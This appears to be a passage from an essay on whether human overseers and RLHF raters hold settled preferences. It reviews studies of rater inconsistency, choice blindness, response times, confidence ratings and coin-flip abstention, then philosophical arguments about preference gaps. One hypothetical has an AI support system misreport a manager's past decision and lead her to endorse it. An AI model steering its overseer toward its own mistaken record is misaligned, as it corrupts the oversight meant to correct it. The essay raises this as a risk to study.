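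A cleaner test would give the same people some items twice in the same wording and others in two wordings, with equal delays. Write *D*_same and *D*_reworded for the average gap between the two ratings in each case. The effect of wording is then

framing effect = *D*_reworded − *D*_same.

If ratings differ by 12 points on average when a question is repeated in the same wording and by 25 when it is reworded, the rewording adds 13 points. If they differ by 12 points in both cases, it adds nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that companies do both, repeating 5 to 8% of items at least 20 items apart and rewording another 10 to 15%. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 rating project.

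### Leaving out the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They didn't identify these raters by repeating or rewording anything. Instead, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and computed for each rater *a* and theme *t*

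inconsistency(*a*, *t*) = Var(*a*'s ratings in *t*) / E[Var(equally many of *a*'s ratings, drawn at random)].

A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across all prompts. The researchers split the raters at the median of this ratio. They then repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

The 18.6% may overstate the effect of the filter. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 (7.3%) flip when only the less consistent half does. The 18.6% is close to the sum of these two percentages.

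The ratio is also a doubtful measure of whether someone has a view. Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from harmless to harmful, so a careful rater should give varied scores within a theme. Someone who rates five increasingly harmful prompts in a theme 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90 gets a high ratio, even if she would give the same scores next week. Someone who gives all five a 90 gets a ratio of zero. The filter may therefore remove people who distinguish between prompts and keep people who condemn a whole topic. That could also explain why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

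### Inattention and better noise models

One objection is that these raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear items, and that they vary with wording and content. But they give no separate figures for those people, and someone who passes every check can still leave one slider untouched. Variation with content also fits inattention rather well. In the kidney experiments, people wavered on hard scenarios but hardly ever on easy ones. In PRISM, however, the largest group of inconsistent ratings concerns greetings, which are among the easiest content to rate, as would happen if people were careless about trivial items.

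A second objection is that better statistics can deal with the noise in the ratings, for instance by estimating a separate error rate for each rater and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference for response A if someone prefers it to response B in 75% of contexts. But they argue that a single noise model treats a score that carries no information about the rater's values in the same way as one that is informative only under a particular wording. In their view, researchers should discard the first kind of score and ask a better question when they find the second. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the inconsistent raters lean towards permissive verdicts, which ordinary noise wouldn't cause, but this depends on the doubtful ratio.

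The reply about different treatments is the stronger one. Designers could add a term for wording to a noise model and find that a rater's answers vary with the wording. But the average over wordings would still depend on which wordings they happened to include.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when somebody swaps their answer. Failing to notice is called choice blindness. Psychologists first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. People picked one of two photographs, received the other, and explained their choice as if they had picked it.

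Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public RLHF dataset. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed a single response and asked the person to justify choosing it. Six of these pages showed the response the person had selected. The other four showed the rejected response, without a label, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. In one trial, a participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other explanation, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

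Wu sorted the justifications by which response they fitted, using language models as coders with manual checks.

| What the justification fitted | Swaps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither: the person objected | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response gave |
| The response swapped in | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
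| Either response | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

### No preference, poor memory or low attention

The 42 justifications that fitted the swapped-in response are the best evidence that people had no settled preference, because those participants found merits in a text they had rejected moments earlier. Many of the pairs also seem to have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People seem to notice more when they care about the topic. Wu reports that in earlier experiments that reversed answers to moral and political questions, participants caught between a third and a half of the reversals.

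Poor memory would also explain much of this. The responses were unfamiliar and up to 500 characters long, and a person can firmly prefer accurate answers yet forget which of two paragraphs they picked. If they trust the page, they can reasonably assume they chose the text in front of them and look for what they liked about it. People may also remember their own position on a moral question more easily than a paragraph about Lucifer.

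The 69 justifications that matched the original choice count against the view that people had no preference. These participants still had their reasons and evidently didn't read the page closely enough to notice that they no longer applied. Wu describes this as implicit memory, but the participants may just have skipped text they thought they had already read. The 71 vague comments are consistent with every explanation.

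Eleven participants objected to at least one swap. Nine others noticed the manipulation but didn't mention it until a questionnaire afterwards. "Undetected" therefore means that the participant didn't report the swap in the justification.

The results show that raters keep poor track of their own choices, but they are much weaker evidence about whether raters had settled preferences. To test that, an experimenter could show both responses again a few days later, without mentioning the earlier choice, and do the same for some pairs that were never swapped. If people return to their original choice equally often in both groups, the swap did not change whatever preference they had. If they move towards the swapped-in response, the false feedback changed their preference or helped create it. Wu leaves such retests to future work but cites earlier experiments in which false feedback about faces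 carried over into later choices, and reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions.

### Relying on an overseer's explanations

The swap changed what participants saw on the justification page but not the choices the software had recorded, so 91% is not an error rate for RLHF labels. In a separate experiment, Wu reversed labels in the training data. Reversing 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who watched accuracy alone could easily miss such errors.

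The human experiment matters more for an AI that asks its overseer to explain a choice. People can give sensible reasons for choices they never made, so asking for reasons is a less reliable way to find out whether someone has a settled view than it seemed. When people didn't notice a swap, their justifications were also indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and writing time.

An AI could use an overseer's explanation to confirm its own mistake. Suppose the support system at the messaging company misreads its log and tells the manager, "You approved deletion for the last family. What was your reason?" She had refused, but she doesn't remember the case and replies that a family's wishes should come first. The system now has a principle that supports its wrong record, and it may apply that principle to the next family.

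The system could avoid suggesting an answer by showing the manager the case again with both options and asking for a decision before mentioning the log. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice, or say how confident they are. The system can also check a criterion stated in advance. If the manager says that the family's wishes come first, the system can give her new cases in which those wishes conflict with the customer's privacy. It can open some cases with the family's grief and others with the customer's privacy, then see whether her decisions follow her criterion or the opening line.

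## Hesitation, stated confidence and the option not to choose

Repeating or rewording a question requires a second answer from the overseer, and often a wait of days. Her first answer can provide some evidence of whether she has a settled view. The support system at the messaging company could record how long the manager takes to answer, ask her how sure she is, and give her a button to decline to choose. Researchers have tested all three methods on people, mostly with choices between lotteries or between kidney patients.

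### Why close calls take longer

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses response times to recover preferences from inconsistent choices. It starts from an old finding in psychology that people answer more slowly when the options are close. This holds for questions with a right answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for matters of taste, such as favourite colours.

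The drift-diffusion model explains this by supposing that people collect noisy evidence until they have enough for one side. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, write the evidence at step *t* as

*X*(*t*) = *X*(*t* − 1) + α(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) + ε(*t*),

where *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*) are the values of the two options, α is a constant between 0 and 1, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance one. The evidence starts at zero. The person picks *x* when it rises above a threshold *b*, and *y* when it falls below −*b*. If the options are equally good, only noise moves the evidence, and with *b* = 10 it takes about 100 steps on average to reach a threshold. If the difference in value adds 0.5 at each step, it takes about 20.

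Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment shows the same pattern. In it, 80 students chose between pairs of lotteries that paid in tokens worth five cents each. In the hard pairs, neither lottery was obviously better. One offered a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that paid between 32 and 56. Students took an average of 14.3 seconds when they first saw a hard pair, compared with 4.8 seconds for pairs in which one lottery was clearly better.

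But students who changed their answers to a hard question between occasions generally took no longer than students who always gave the same answer. Response times therefore helped identify hard questions but were little help in predicting which students would change their answers. They were somewhat more informative in the kidney experiments, where people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and slower answers went with slightly lower stability.

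A slow answer from the manager could mean that she has clear priorities that rank the two options almost equally. She could also be taking care over an important case, or have no priorities to apply. Outside a laboratory, she could have been interrupted.

### Which way a wavering person leans

Suppose the manager has answered the same request 100 times and said yes 70 times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that we can't safely conclude from this that she prefers yes. Yes might seem better to her by 1 point on those 70 occasions, and no better by 4 points on the other 30. On average, no would then be ahead by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points.

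Response times can expose a case like this, because the 30 strongly felt answers should be fast. Let *p* be the probability that she says yes, with *p* above ½, and let *F*_yes(*t*) and *F*_no(*t*) be the shares of her yes and no answers that arrive within *t* seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she likes yes at least as much as no if, for every *t*,

*F*_no(*t*) ≤ (*p* / (1 − *p*)) *F*_yes(*t*).

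Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* makes the condition easier to interpret. It means that if we started all 100 answers at the same moment and counted them as they came in, yes would never be behind. If 20 noes and 10 yeses arrived in the first two seconds, the condition would fail, even though yes eventually won 70 to 30. The proof assumes that larger differences in value produce faster answers, but the noise can have any shape.

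If the noise is symmetric, response times also help predict preferences between options nobody has asked the manager to compare. Suppose she usually prefers keeping the messages to deleting them at once, and also to deleting them after a year. If she takes longer to decide when the alternative is deletion after a year, then that option is closer in value to keeping them, so she should prefer it to immediate deletion.

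Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that when her choices are noisy, the response times to compare are percentiles set by how often she picks each option, rather than means or medians. Suppose she picks "keep" over immediate deletion 80% of the time. The momentary difference in value then falls below zero 20% of the time and, by symmetry, exceeds twice its average 20% of the time. These largest differences produce the fastest "keep" answers, which are 0.2/0.8 = 25% of all "keep" answers. The 25th percentile of her "keep" times therefore corresponds to a difference of twice the average. If she picks "keep" over later deletion 60% of the time, the matching time is the 67th percentile (0.4/0.6). The longer of these two times indicates the smaller average difference in value.

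These results need many answers to the same question, which a busy manager won't give. They also depend on there being an average value to recover. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let the noise represent tastes that change from one occasion to the next. A manager who puts grief first on most days and privacy first on the others could easily meet their condition for yes. Meeting it would show which way she leans on average, but she might still have no settled view.

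### Asking people how sure they are

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people directly about their doubts. In one experiment, 500 people each saw lotteries that paid between $15 and $25 with a stated probability and otherwise nothing. For each one, they typed in the certain amount that was worth as much to them. On the next screen, they rated their certainty, from 0 to 100% in steps of 5, that they valued the lottery within 50 cents of that amount. Enke and Graeber define cognitive uncertainty as 100% minus this rating. It was above zero for 83% of the valuations.

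Their model predicts that unsure people stay close to a default, which is the answer they would give without thinking. The average answer is

λ × (best answer) + (1 − λ) × (default),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the person's thinking is noisier. For lotteries, the default lies somewhere in the middle of the range. People who are unsure should therefore overvalue unlikely prizes and undervalue likely ones. Enke and Graeber's regression gives these values for a $20 prize:

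| Chance of winning | Value to someone 100% certain | Value to someone 50% certain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.40 | $7.24 |
| 90% | $17.08 | $13.56 |

Without the confidence question, we might conclude that the second person likes long shots and dislikes small risks. People's probability estimates showed the same pull towards the middle. In *Cognitive uncertainty*, a column about this research, Enke and Graeber recall that in 2011 intelligence officers gave President Obama estimates between 30% and 95% for the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound. Obama called it 50:50, which Enke and Graeber take to mean "I don't know". An overseer who rates a response 50 out of 100 may mean the same thing.

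Stated confidence is fairly stable. When people saw the same lottery twice, their two statements of uncertainty correlated at 0.70. But about half of the variation was between people, some of whom were less sure about everything, so an AI would need to compare the manager's confidence with her usual level.

The link to changed answers is weaker. People who were less sure gave more variable answers when a problem came up again, but the correlation was only 0.27 for lotteries and 0.30 for probability estimates. Two answers are a crude measure of how variable someone is, so the true link may be stronger. Still, many people's confidence did not match how consistently they answered.

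Low confidence also doesn't show that a person lacks a preference. In another treatment, Enke and Graeber replaced a probability such as 10% with an expression like (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. This made people less sure and pulled their answers further towards the middle, although the lotteries hadn't changed. Someone with a settled attitude to risk may be unsure because the arithmetic is hard. Enke and Graeber warn that their measure doesn't identify where the doubt comes from. They also ask people how close they came to their true valuation, which presupposes that people have one.

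People who are unsure are also easier to influence. *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2021), a related study of choices between earlier and later payments, found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. If the support system shows its prediction next to the question, an undecided manager may well agree with it, and the log will then record a correct prediction.

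### A button for not choosing

*Indecision Modeling* reports two studies that let people avoid choosing between two kidney patients, described by age, drinking and number of dependents. In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 pairs, and another 62 could also "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip for 275 of their 930 answers, or 30%.

If those people saw no difference between the patients, we could recover the result of the forced vote by splitting each coin flip evenly. If their indecision carried no information, we could drop the coin flips. Neither works:

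| Votes counted | Patient most people chose | Other patient |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83.4% | 16.6% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips dropped | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips split evenly | 77.3% | 22.7% |

The researchers rejected both assumptions (p < 0.01). If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who chose to flip a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose. This implies that many of them had a leaning and declined to act on it.

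The clearest example is a choice between two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose who got a kidney, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin instead, most did. An AI trained on the forced choices would become nearly certain that one drink a week decides who gets a kidney. The people who flipped may have had a firm view that one drink is too small a difference to decide this.

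In the second study, 132 people answered 40 random pairs each with the coin available, and 132 others answered the same pairs without it. The researchers then compared five rules that might lie behind a coin flip. Each rule gives a score *S* to patient 1, to patient 2 and to the coin (numbered 0), and the probability of response *r* is

*p*(*r*) = exp(*S_r*) / (exp(*S*₀) + exp(*S*₁) + exp(*S*₂)).

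Under the "too similar" rule, each patient's score is their value minus the other patient's value, and the coin has a fixed score λ. With λ = 1, someone flips the coin 58% of the time when the patients have equal value and 27% of the time when one patient's value is 2 points higher.

The researchers fitted each rule to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. They left out the 26 people who never used the coin. They compared the rules with a standard choice model, random guessing and a small neural network.

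| Model | When the person flips a coin | Best fit, coin allowed (106 people) | Best fit, forced choice (132 people) | Typical probability given to the actual answer, coin allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too similar | The patients are close in value | 29 | 26 | 0.43 |
| Too different | The patients are far apart in value | 11 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Both too bad | Both fall below a threshold | 8 | 1 | 0.41 |
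| Both good | Both are above a threshold | 22 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Conflict | Neither is ahead by enough on every feature | 0 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Standard model | No special rule | 5 | 4 | 0.41 |
| Random guessing | At random | 1 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Neural network | No stated rule | 30 | 61 | 0.32 |

(The last column converts the median log-likelihood on unseen answers into a probability.)

No single rule describes most people, and none predicts them very well. The best rule gave the actual answer a probability of about 0.44, compared with 0.33 for a blind guess among three responses. With 20 test answers per person, some rules must have ranked first for a person by luck. The forced choices were even less informative about reasons, since the opposite explanations "too similar" and "too different" fitted them equally well. An AI that sees only forced choices will struggle to tell when its overseer would rather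 not choose.

The conflict rule, which comes closest to a preference gap, was not the best fit for anyone's choices when the coin was available. But the rule doesn't allow an advantage on one feature to make up for a disadvantage on another, so its failure counts more against this strict version than against preference gaps in general. The researchers also suggest that some people flip a coin because it seems fair, or to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

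### Changing an answer on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva designed their lottery experiment to find out why people change their answers. In the first part, each of ten questions came up four times, far apart and without warning. On one of the four occasions, students could pay one token to have the computer flip a coin for them. In a later part, the experimenters told students in advance that they would see seven of the questions three times in a row. They paid each student for one randomly chosen round from these parts, so nobody could spread their risk across rounds by mixing answers.

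When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed at least one answer. When they knew they were seeing the same question three times in a row, 71% still did, which is harder to explain by forgetfulness, a slip or a change of mood. In both parts, nearly all the changes were on hard questions. The coin was also used, with 29% of the students paying for it at least once.

| Changed answers when repeats were far apart | Changed answers to announced repeats | Share of students |
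|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6% |
| Yes | No | 23% |
| Yes | Yes | 61% |
| Other patterns | | 10% |

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the inconsistency was deliberate. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study read the students' explanations and agreed that 79% of those who changed their answer after being told a question would be repeated had done so on purpose. Another 12% had changed their minds, and only one student claimed to be indifferent. Wu's swapped-answer experiment showed that people can explain choices they never made, so these accounts need some support from behaviour. The costly coin gives them a little support, because a student who pays for it clearly didn't press the wrong button out of habit.

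The second and third answers to an announced hard question took a median of two seconds, about the time needed to move the mouse, even among students who changed their answers. So a fast answer isn't proof of a settled view either. If the manager has just considered a similar case, she may answer quickly whether or not her view is settled.

People also change their answers when the choice doesn't involve lotteries. In a shorter experiment, 57 students chose three times in a row between $13 for each of three people and a split that gave $17 to the student, $27 to another person and $1 to the third. They knew the question was being repeated, and 42% changed their answer. This trade-off between equality and total benefit is much closer than a lottery to what an overseer might face. When lottery stakes were ten times the original, 13 of 26 students changed their answers.

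An AI can easily repeat a case and tell its manager that it is doing so. If she knows the case is the same and gives two different answers a few seconds apart, forgetting and changes of mood are not good explanations. She may want variety, as in her trial that grants half of the requests, or she may be unable to rank the options and feel that always picking the same one would be arbitrary. The AI would have to ask her which it is, and if she wants variety, it should treat that as a policy to carry out.

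### Whether randomizing reveals a preference gap

If someone ranks all the options, a wish to flip a coin might mean that two of them are tied. Adding a dollar to one side should break a tie, and the test that improves one option slightly relies on this. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) gave people lists of choices in which one option stayed fixed and the other varied from row to row, and let them randomize in any row. Most people randomized in most questions, and over very large ranges of values, which ties can't explain.

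Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), tested whether people lack a complete ranking when they don't know the odds. In their first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that no complete ranking satisfying certainty independence could produce. Certainty independence requires that a preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed with the same sure outcome. Those participants might have had a complete ranking that broke this condition, or no complete ranking at all.

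The second experiment separated the two. About half of the subjects behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. In this kind of model, which economists name after Truman Bewley, a person considers several estimates of the odds, prefers an option only if it comes out ahead on all of them, and otherwise has no preference. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* rules out three other explanations for the pattern: choice mistakes, distorted probabilities, and ties that don't carry over from one pair of options to the next.

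Other researchers disagree about how common this is. *Difficult Decisions* reports an experiment designed to detect behaviour that no complete ranking could explain, and finds that such behaviour is associated with deliberate randomizing. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the competing explanations for why people choose mixtures of two options. Ordinary randomness in choice explained most of the data, and incomplete preferences explained only a small part. Both results could be right if the experiments used different kinds of choices, since people who don't know the odds have more reason to lack a ranking. An AI whose overseer asks for a coin flip therefore has good reason to ask another question rather than conclude that the overseer has no view.

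### Language models that rarely flip the coin

An AI that predicts its overseer's answers should also predict when she would decline to choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models 14 kidney scenarios from the *Indecision Modeling* research, with a coin flip as a third option. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and each generally went through the scenarios 60 times.

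The models very rarely chose the coin flip. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. The researchers tried four other wordings of the third option: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, and "I need more information". The models still rarely chose it, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

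The set-up mattered a little. In the main experiment, each model could see its earlier answers. When the researchers removed that history, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two of the 14 scenarios, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 each always did in one. Gemini therefore flipped at least 14% of the time and the other two at least 7%, compared with 30% for people in the first *Indecision Modeling* study. In Gemini's two scenarios, the patients differed only in how much they drank, and people also tended to flip in such cases. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flip almost always, but much of their output was gibberish by then.

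This experiment asked the models to choose for themselves, so it doesn't show that they would fail to predict a person's indecision. To test that, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 27B) on human decisions. They trained the models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's other ten. Before training, none of the models ever took the coin. Afterwards they took it often, and their overall accuracy rose (from 45% to 66% for Qwen).

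The trained models still flipped the coin in the wrong places. More than 60% of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. If people flipped about 30% of the time here too, about 70% of randomly placed flips would be wrong, so the trained models may have done little better than chance.

The models failed partly because the training examples described the patients but not the person deciding, so a model couldn't know whether that person flipped the coin often or never. More information about the person could remove this ignorance. In a second test, Dickerson and colleagues showed eight of the larger models 20 of a person's decisions and asked them to predict the other 20. With the coin available, the models were right 43 to 54% of the time, and the examples helped little overall. A small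 neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 76% of the time, so the examples did contain useful information about the person.

In *Indecision Modeling*, a network of the same design as the small one gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 0.32, slightly worse than blind guessing, even though it fitted the training answers almost perfectly. A predictor can be right most of the time and still do this badly if it is nearly certain when it's wrong. An AI that relied on such a network would seldom see a reason to ask its overseer anything.

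All of these language models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) addresses a different kind of uncertainty in kidney allocation. It uses American transplant records to predict whether a patient in the first 100 places on the offer list will accept a donor's kidney, and measures how uncertain that prediction is. The records show what happened to each kidney, so there is always a fact to predict. A system that defers only when its prediction is uncertain would not defer when comparing the patients who have three and four drinks a week, because it could predict the forced choice with near certainty.

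The same would happen at the messaging company if the manager could only click "delete" or "keep". A predictor trained on that log can't output "undecided", however accurate it becomes, so it will output a decision for every family that writes in. The company could add separate buttons for "either is fine", "I need more information" and "I can't decide", since each calls for something different from the AI. A tired manager might press "I can't decide" to clear her queue, so the system should bring some of those cases back when she is less busy.

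## Small improvements and two closed boxes: missing preferences versus unknown ones

When the manager at the messaging company presses "I can't decide", she may have no preference between deleting the messages and keeping them, or she may have one but not know what it is. Philosophers have argued about this difference for decades, mostly using examples about choosing between careers or desserts.

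Suppose a woman could become either a lawyer or a poet, a choice that Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Law pays better, but poetry is more fulfilling. After months of thought, she prefers neither. The law firm then offers another $500 a year. She would like the extra money, but she still can't choose.

The small-improvement argument uses this to show that she isn't exactly indifferent between the original careers:

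1. She prefers neither law nor poetry.
2. She prefers law with the extra $500 to law without it.
3. She doesn't prefer law with the extra $500 to poetry.
4. If law and poetry were equally good in her eyes, she would prefer anything better than law to poetry as well. By step 2, she would then prefer law with the extra $500 to poetry, which contradicts step 3. So they aren't equally good in her eyes.

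She therefore has a preference gap. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called this insensitivity to improvements the "mark of incommensurability". Ruth Chang, who named the argument, traces it to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang adds that every step must use the same standard of comparison. If steps 1 and 3 were about fulfilment and step 2 about pay, the conclusion would not follow.

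Step 4 also assumes that if two options each tie with a third, they tie with each other. Someone who thinks every pair of options is either ranked or tied could drop this assumption and say that poetry ties with law both before and after the raise.

Chang uses "incommensurability" to mean the lack of a common unit of measurement, which is not enough to create a preference gap. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life. Other philosophers use "incommensurability" differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds no consensus on the meaning of "incomparability" either.

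### A preference she can't identify

The rival reading is that the woman does prefer one career but doesn't know which. Donald Regan defended full comparability in *Value, Comparability, and Choice* (1997). On this reading, steps 1 and 3 describe what she can tell about her preferences, and it is a mistake to conclude from her ignorance that she has no preference.

Suppose law is worth *v* dollars a year more to her than poetry, where *v* is negative if she prefers poetry. She knows only that *v* is between −10,000 and 10,000. If every value in that range is equally likely, the raise increases the chance that law is better for her from 50% to only 52.5%, so it isn't surprising that she still hesitates.

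Suppose instead that she has a gap, because she has no exact rate for trading pay against fulfilment. At some of the rates she finds acceptable, law is ahead by up to $10,000 a year, and at others poetry is ahead by as much. A raise of $500 again doesn't settle the choice, but a raise of more than $10,000 does on either reading.

If she gave every value of *v* the same probability, law's average advantage would be zero before the raise and $500 after it, so if she goes by averages, she should choose law with the raise. But people rarely have such exact probabilities about their own preferences. If she can't say whether the average is a little above zero or a few thousand dollars below it, her ignorance can still explain why she hesitates.

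The overseer can therefore have the same problem as the AI. If the support system asks the manager whether she has a view about the messages, she may not know. Even if she has a hidden preference, it may not be a settled view, because her answers may still be inconsistent. She might form a settled view by discovering what she prefers.

### When the person knows all the facts

Chang gives two reasons to doubt that ignorance explains every such case. One is that people have authority over some questions about themselves. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds that neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. The question is only how the desserts taste to that person right now, so it's hard to see what information is missing. Chang says the same of a more serious choice, between severe pain for a week and a moderate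 headache for a year.

Chang allows for a margin of error in such judgments, and says that if the cream makes too little difference, we should add more until the pie is definitely better than before. But a person may notice a small improvement to a pie and still be bad at comparing pies with sorbets. The improvement from the cream could be well above the margin of error for comparing the two pies but well below the margin for comparing a pie with a sorbet. People can also know the facts and still be unsure how much they value something. Enke and Graeber's participants knew the prizes and the odds, but usually had some doubt about their valuations.

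Chang's other reason is that a decision requires only enough confidence for the stakes, not knowledge. If you're on your way to work and fairly sure you turned off the kitchen lights, you don't need to go back and check, but you would need to be much surer that you hadn't left a baby in the car. Chang thinks people can likewise be sure enough that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equally good. But Chang's replies are less convincing for careers than for desserts. Months of failed deliberation could mean either that the woman has no preference or that she is bad at finding it, and she doesn't know what thirty years as a poet would be like.

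Vagueness makes it even harder to tell a gap from ignorance. Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from the vagueness of "better than". A reddish-orange patch may be a borderline case of red, and law may be a borderline case of "better than poetry". Philosophers disagree about whether borderline cases have hidden answers. Epistemicists believe that red begins at an exact shade, but that nobody can find out which. On their view, the woman may have an exact ranking that she can never discover. Supervaluationists believe that there are many acceptable ways to draw the line, called sharpenings, and that none is uniquely correct. On their view, it's true that law is better than, worse than or exactly as good as poetry, because this holds on every sharpening, even though none of the three is true by itself.

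If the epistemicists are right, knowing all the ordinary facts wouldn't reveal the woman's ranking. No number of queries would reveal it to an AI either, so the AI couldn't tell whether she had a ranking it couldn't discover or no ranking at all.

### The dollar in the closed box

In *Take the Sugar*, Hare (2010) raised a problem about gambles for people with preference gaps. In a version with careers, a fair coin determines which of two closed boxes holds the law contract and which the poetry contract. Someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The woman must take one box without looking inside.

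| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Law | Poetry |
| Right | Poetry + $1 | Law + $1 |

The argument for taking the right-hand box is that both boxes give her an even chance of each career, and the right-hand one also gives her a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson base this argument on a principle called stochastic dominance. Under this principle, she should prefer gamble *G* to gamble *H* if, for every possible outcome *X*, *G* is at least as likely as *H* to give her something she likes at least as much as *X*, and for some *X* it is more likely. Each box gives her a 50% chance of something she likes at least as much as law. The right-hand box also gives her a 50% chance of something she likes at least as much as law plus a dollar, while the left-hand box gives her no chance of that. The same holds for poetry.

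They also compare the boxes on pay and fulfilment separately. Suppose law pays $60,000 a year more and the extra dollar is also paid yearly. If the coin lands heads, the right-hand box pays $59,999 less than the left, and if it lands tails, it pays $60,001 more. On average, the right-hand box pays a dollar more and is equally fulfilling, because the gain in fulfilment on heads cancels the loss on tails.

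The argument that she has no reason to prefer the right-hand box starts from what she would think if she could see inside the boxes. She would be comparing law with poetry plus a dollar if the coin landed heads, or poetry with law plus a dollar if it landed tails, and she has no preference in either case. She already knows that she won't prefer the contents of the right-hand box, so it seems odd to require her to prefer the box. Philosophers including Miriam Schoenfield defend this reasoning.

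Francis and Gustafsson reply that people shouldn't always adopt an attitude just because they know they would have it with full information. Suppose both boxes contain the same law contract, and a coin decides which one gets the dollar. The woman knows she wouldn't be indifferent if she could see inside, yet she should be indifferent now. This weakens the appeal to her better-informed self, but it doesn't show that she should avoid having no preference.

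They have a stronger objection to one natural defence of the argument, which counts a case as neutral whenever she prefers neither outcome. On that defence, she should prefer a box if its contents are sometimes better and never worse. Suppose there are three boxes and three equally likely results.

| Box | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Law + $1 | Poetry | Law |
| B | Law | Law + $1 | Poetry |
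| C | Poetry | Law | Law + $1 |

Box A is better than box B if result 1 comes up, and otherwise she has no preference between their contents. So she should prefer A to B. By the same reasoning, she should prefer B to C and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, although every box offers the same prizes with the same chances.

In *Stochastic Dominance and Opaque Sweetening*, Bader (2017) also argues that stochastic dominance should decide such cases, even when some outcomes aren't comparable. The case for taking the dollar seems stronger to me than the case against, but that case leaves open whether people should have preference gaps at all.

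Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, argue against many kinds of gap in the ranking of what is better for people or morally better. Their argument uses two main principles. The first is that a gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Together with a few modest assumptions, these principles rule out the gaps.

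Francis and Gustafsson reject the preference version of the principle about outcomes. They imagine a choice between two job offers. One has a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone could reasonably prefer the certain package because its salary and holiday are both better than the gamble's averages, yet have no preference between that package and either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

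### If she has a preference but doesn't know it

The dollar plainly decides the matter if the woman has a hidden preference. Let law again be worth *v* dollars more to her than poetry. If the coin lands heads, the right-hand box is worth 1 − *v* dollars more to her than the left, and if it lands tails, 1 + *v* dollars more. The average is

½(1 − *v*) + ½(1 + *v*) = 1.

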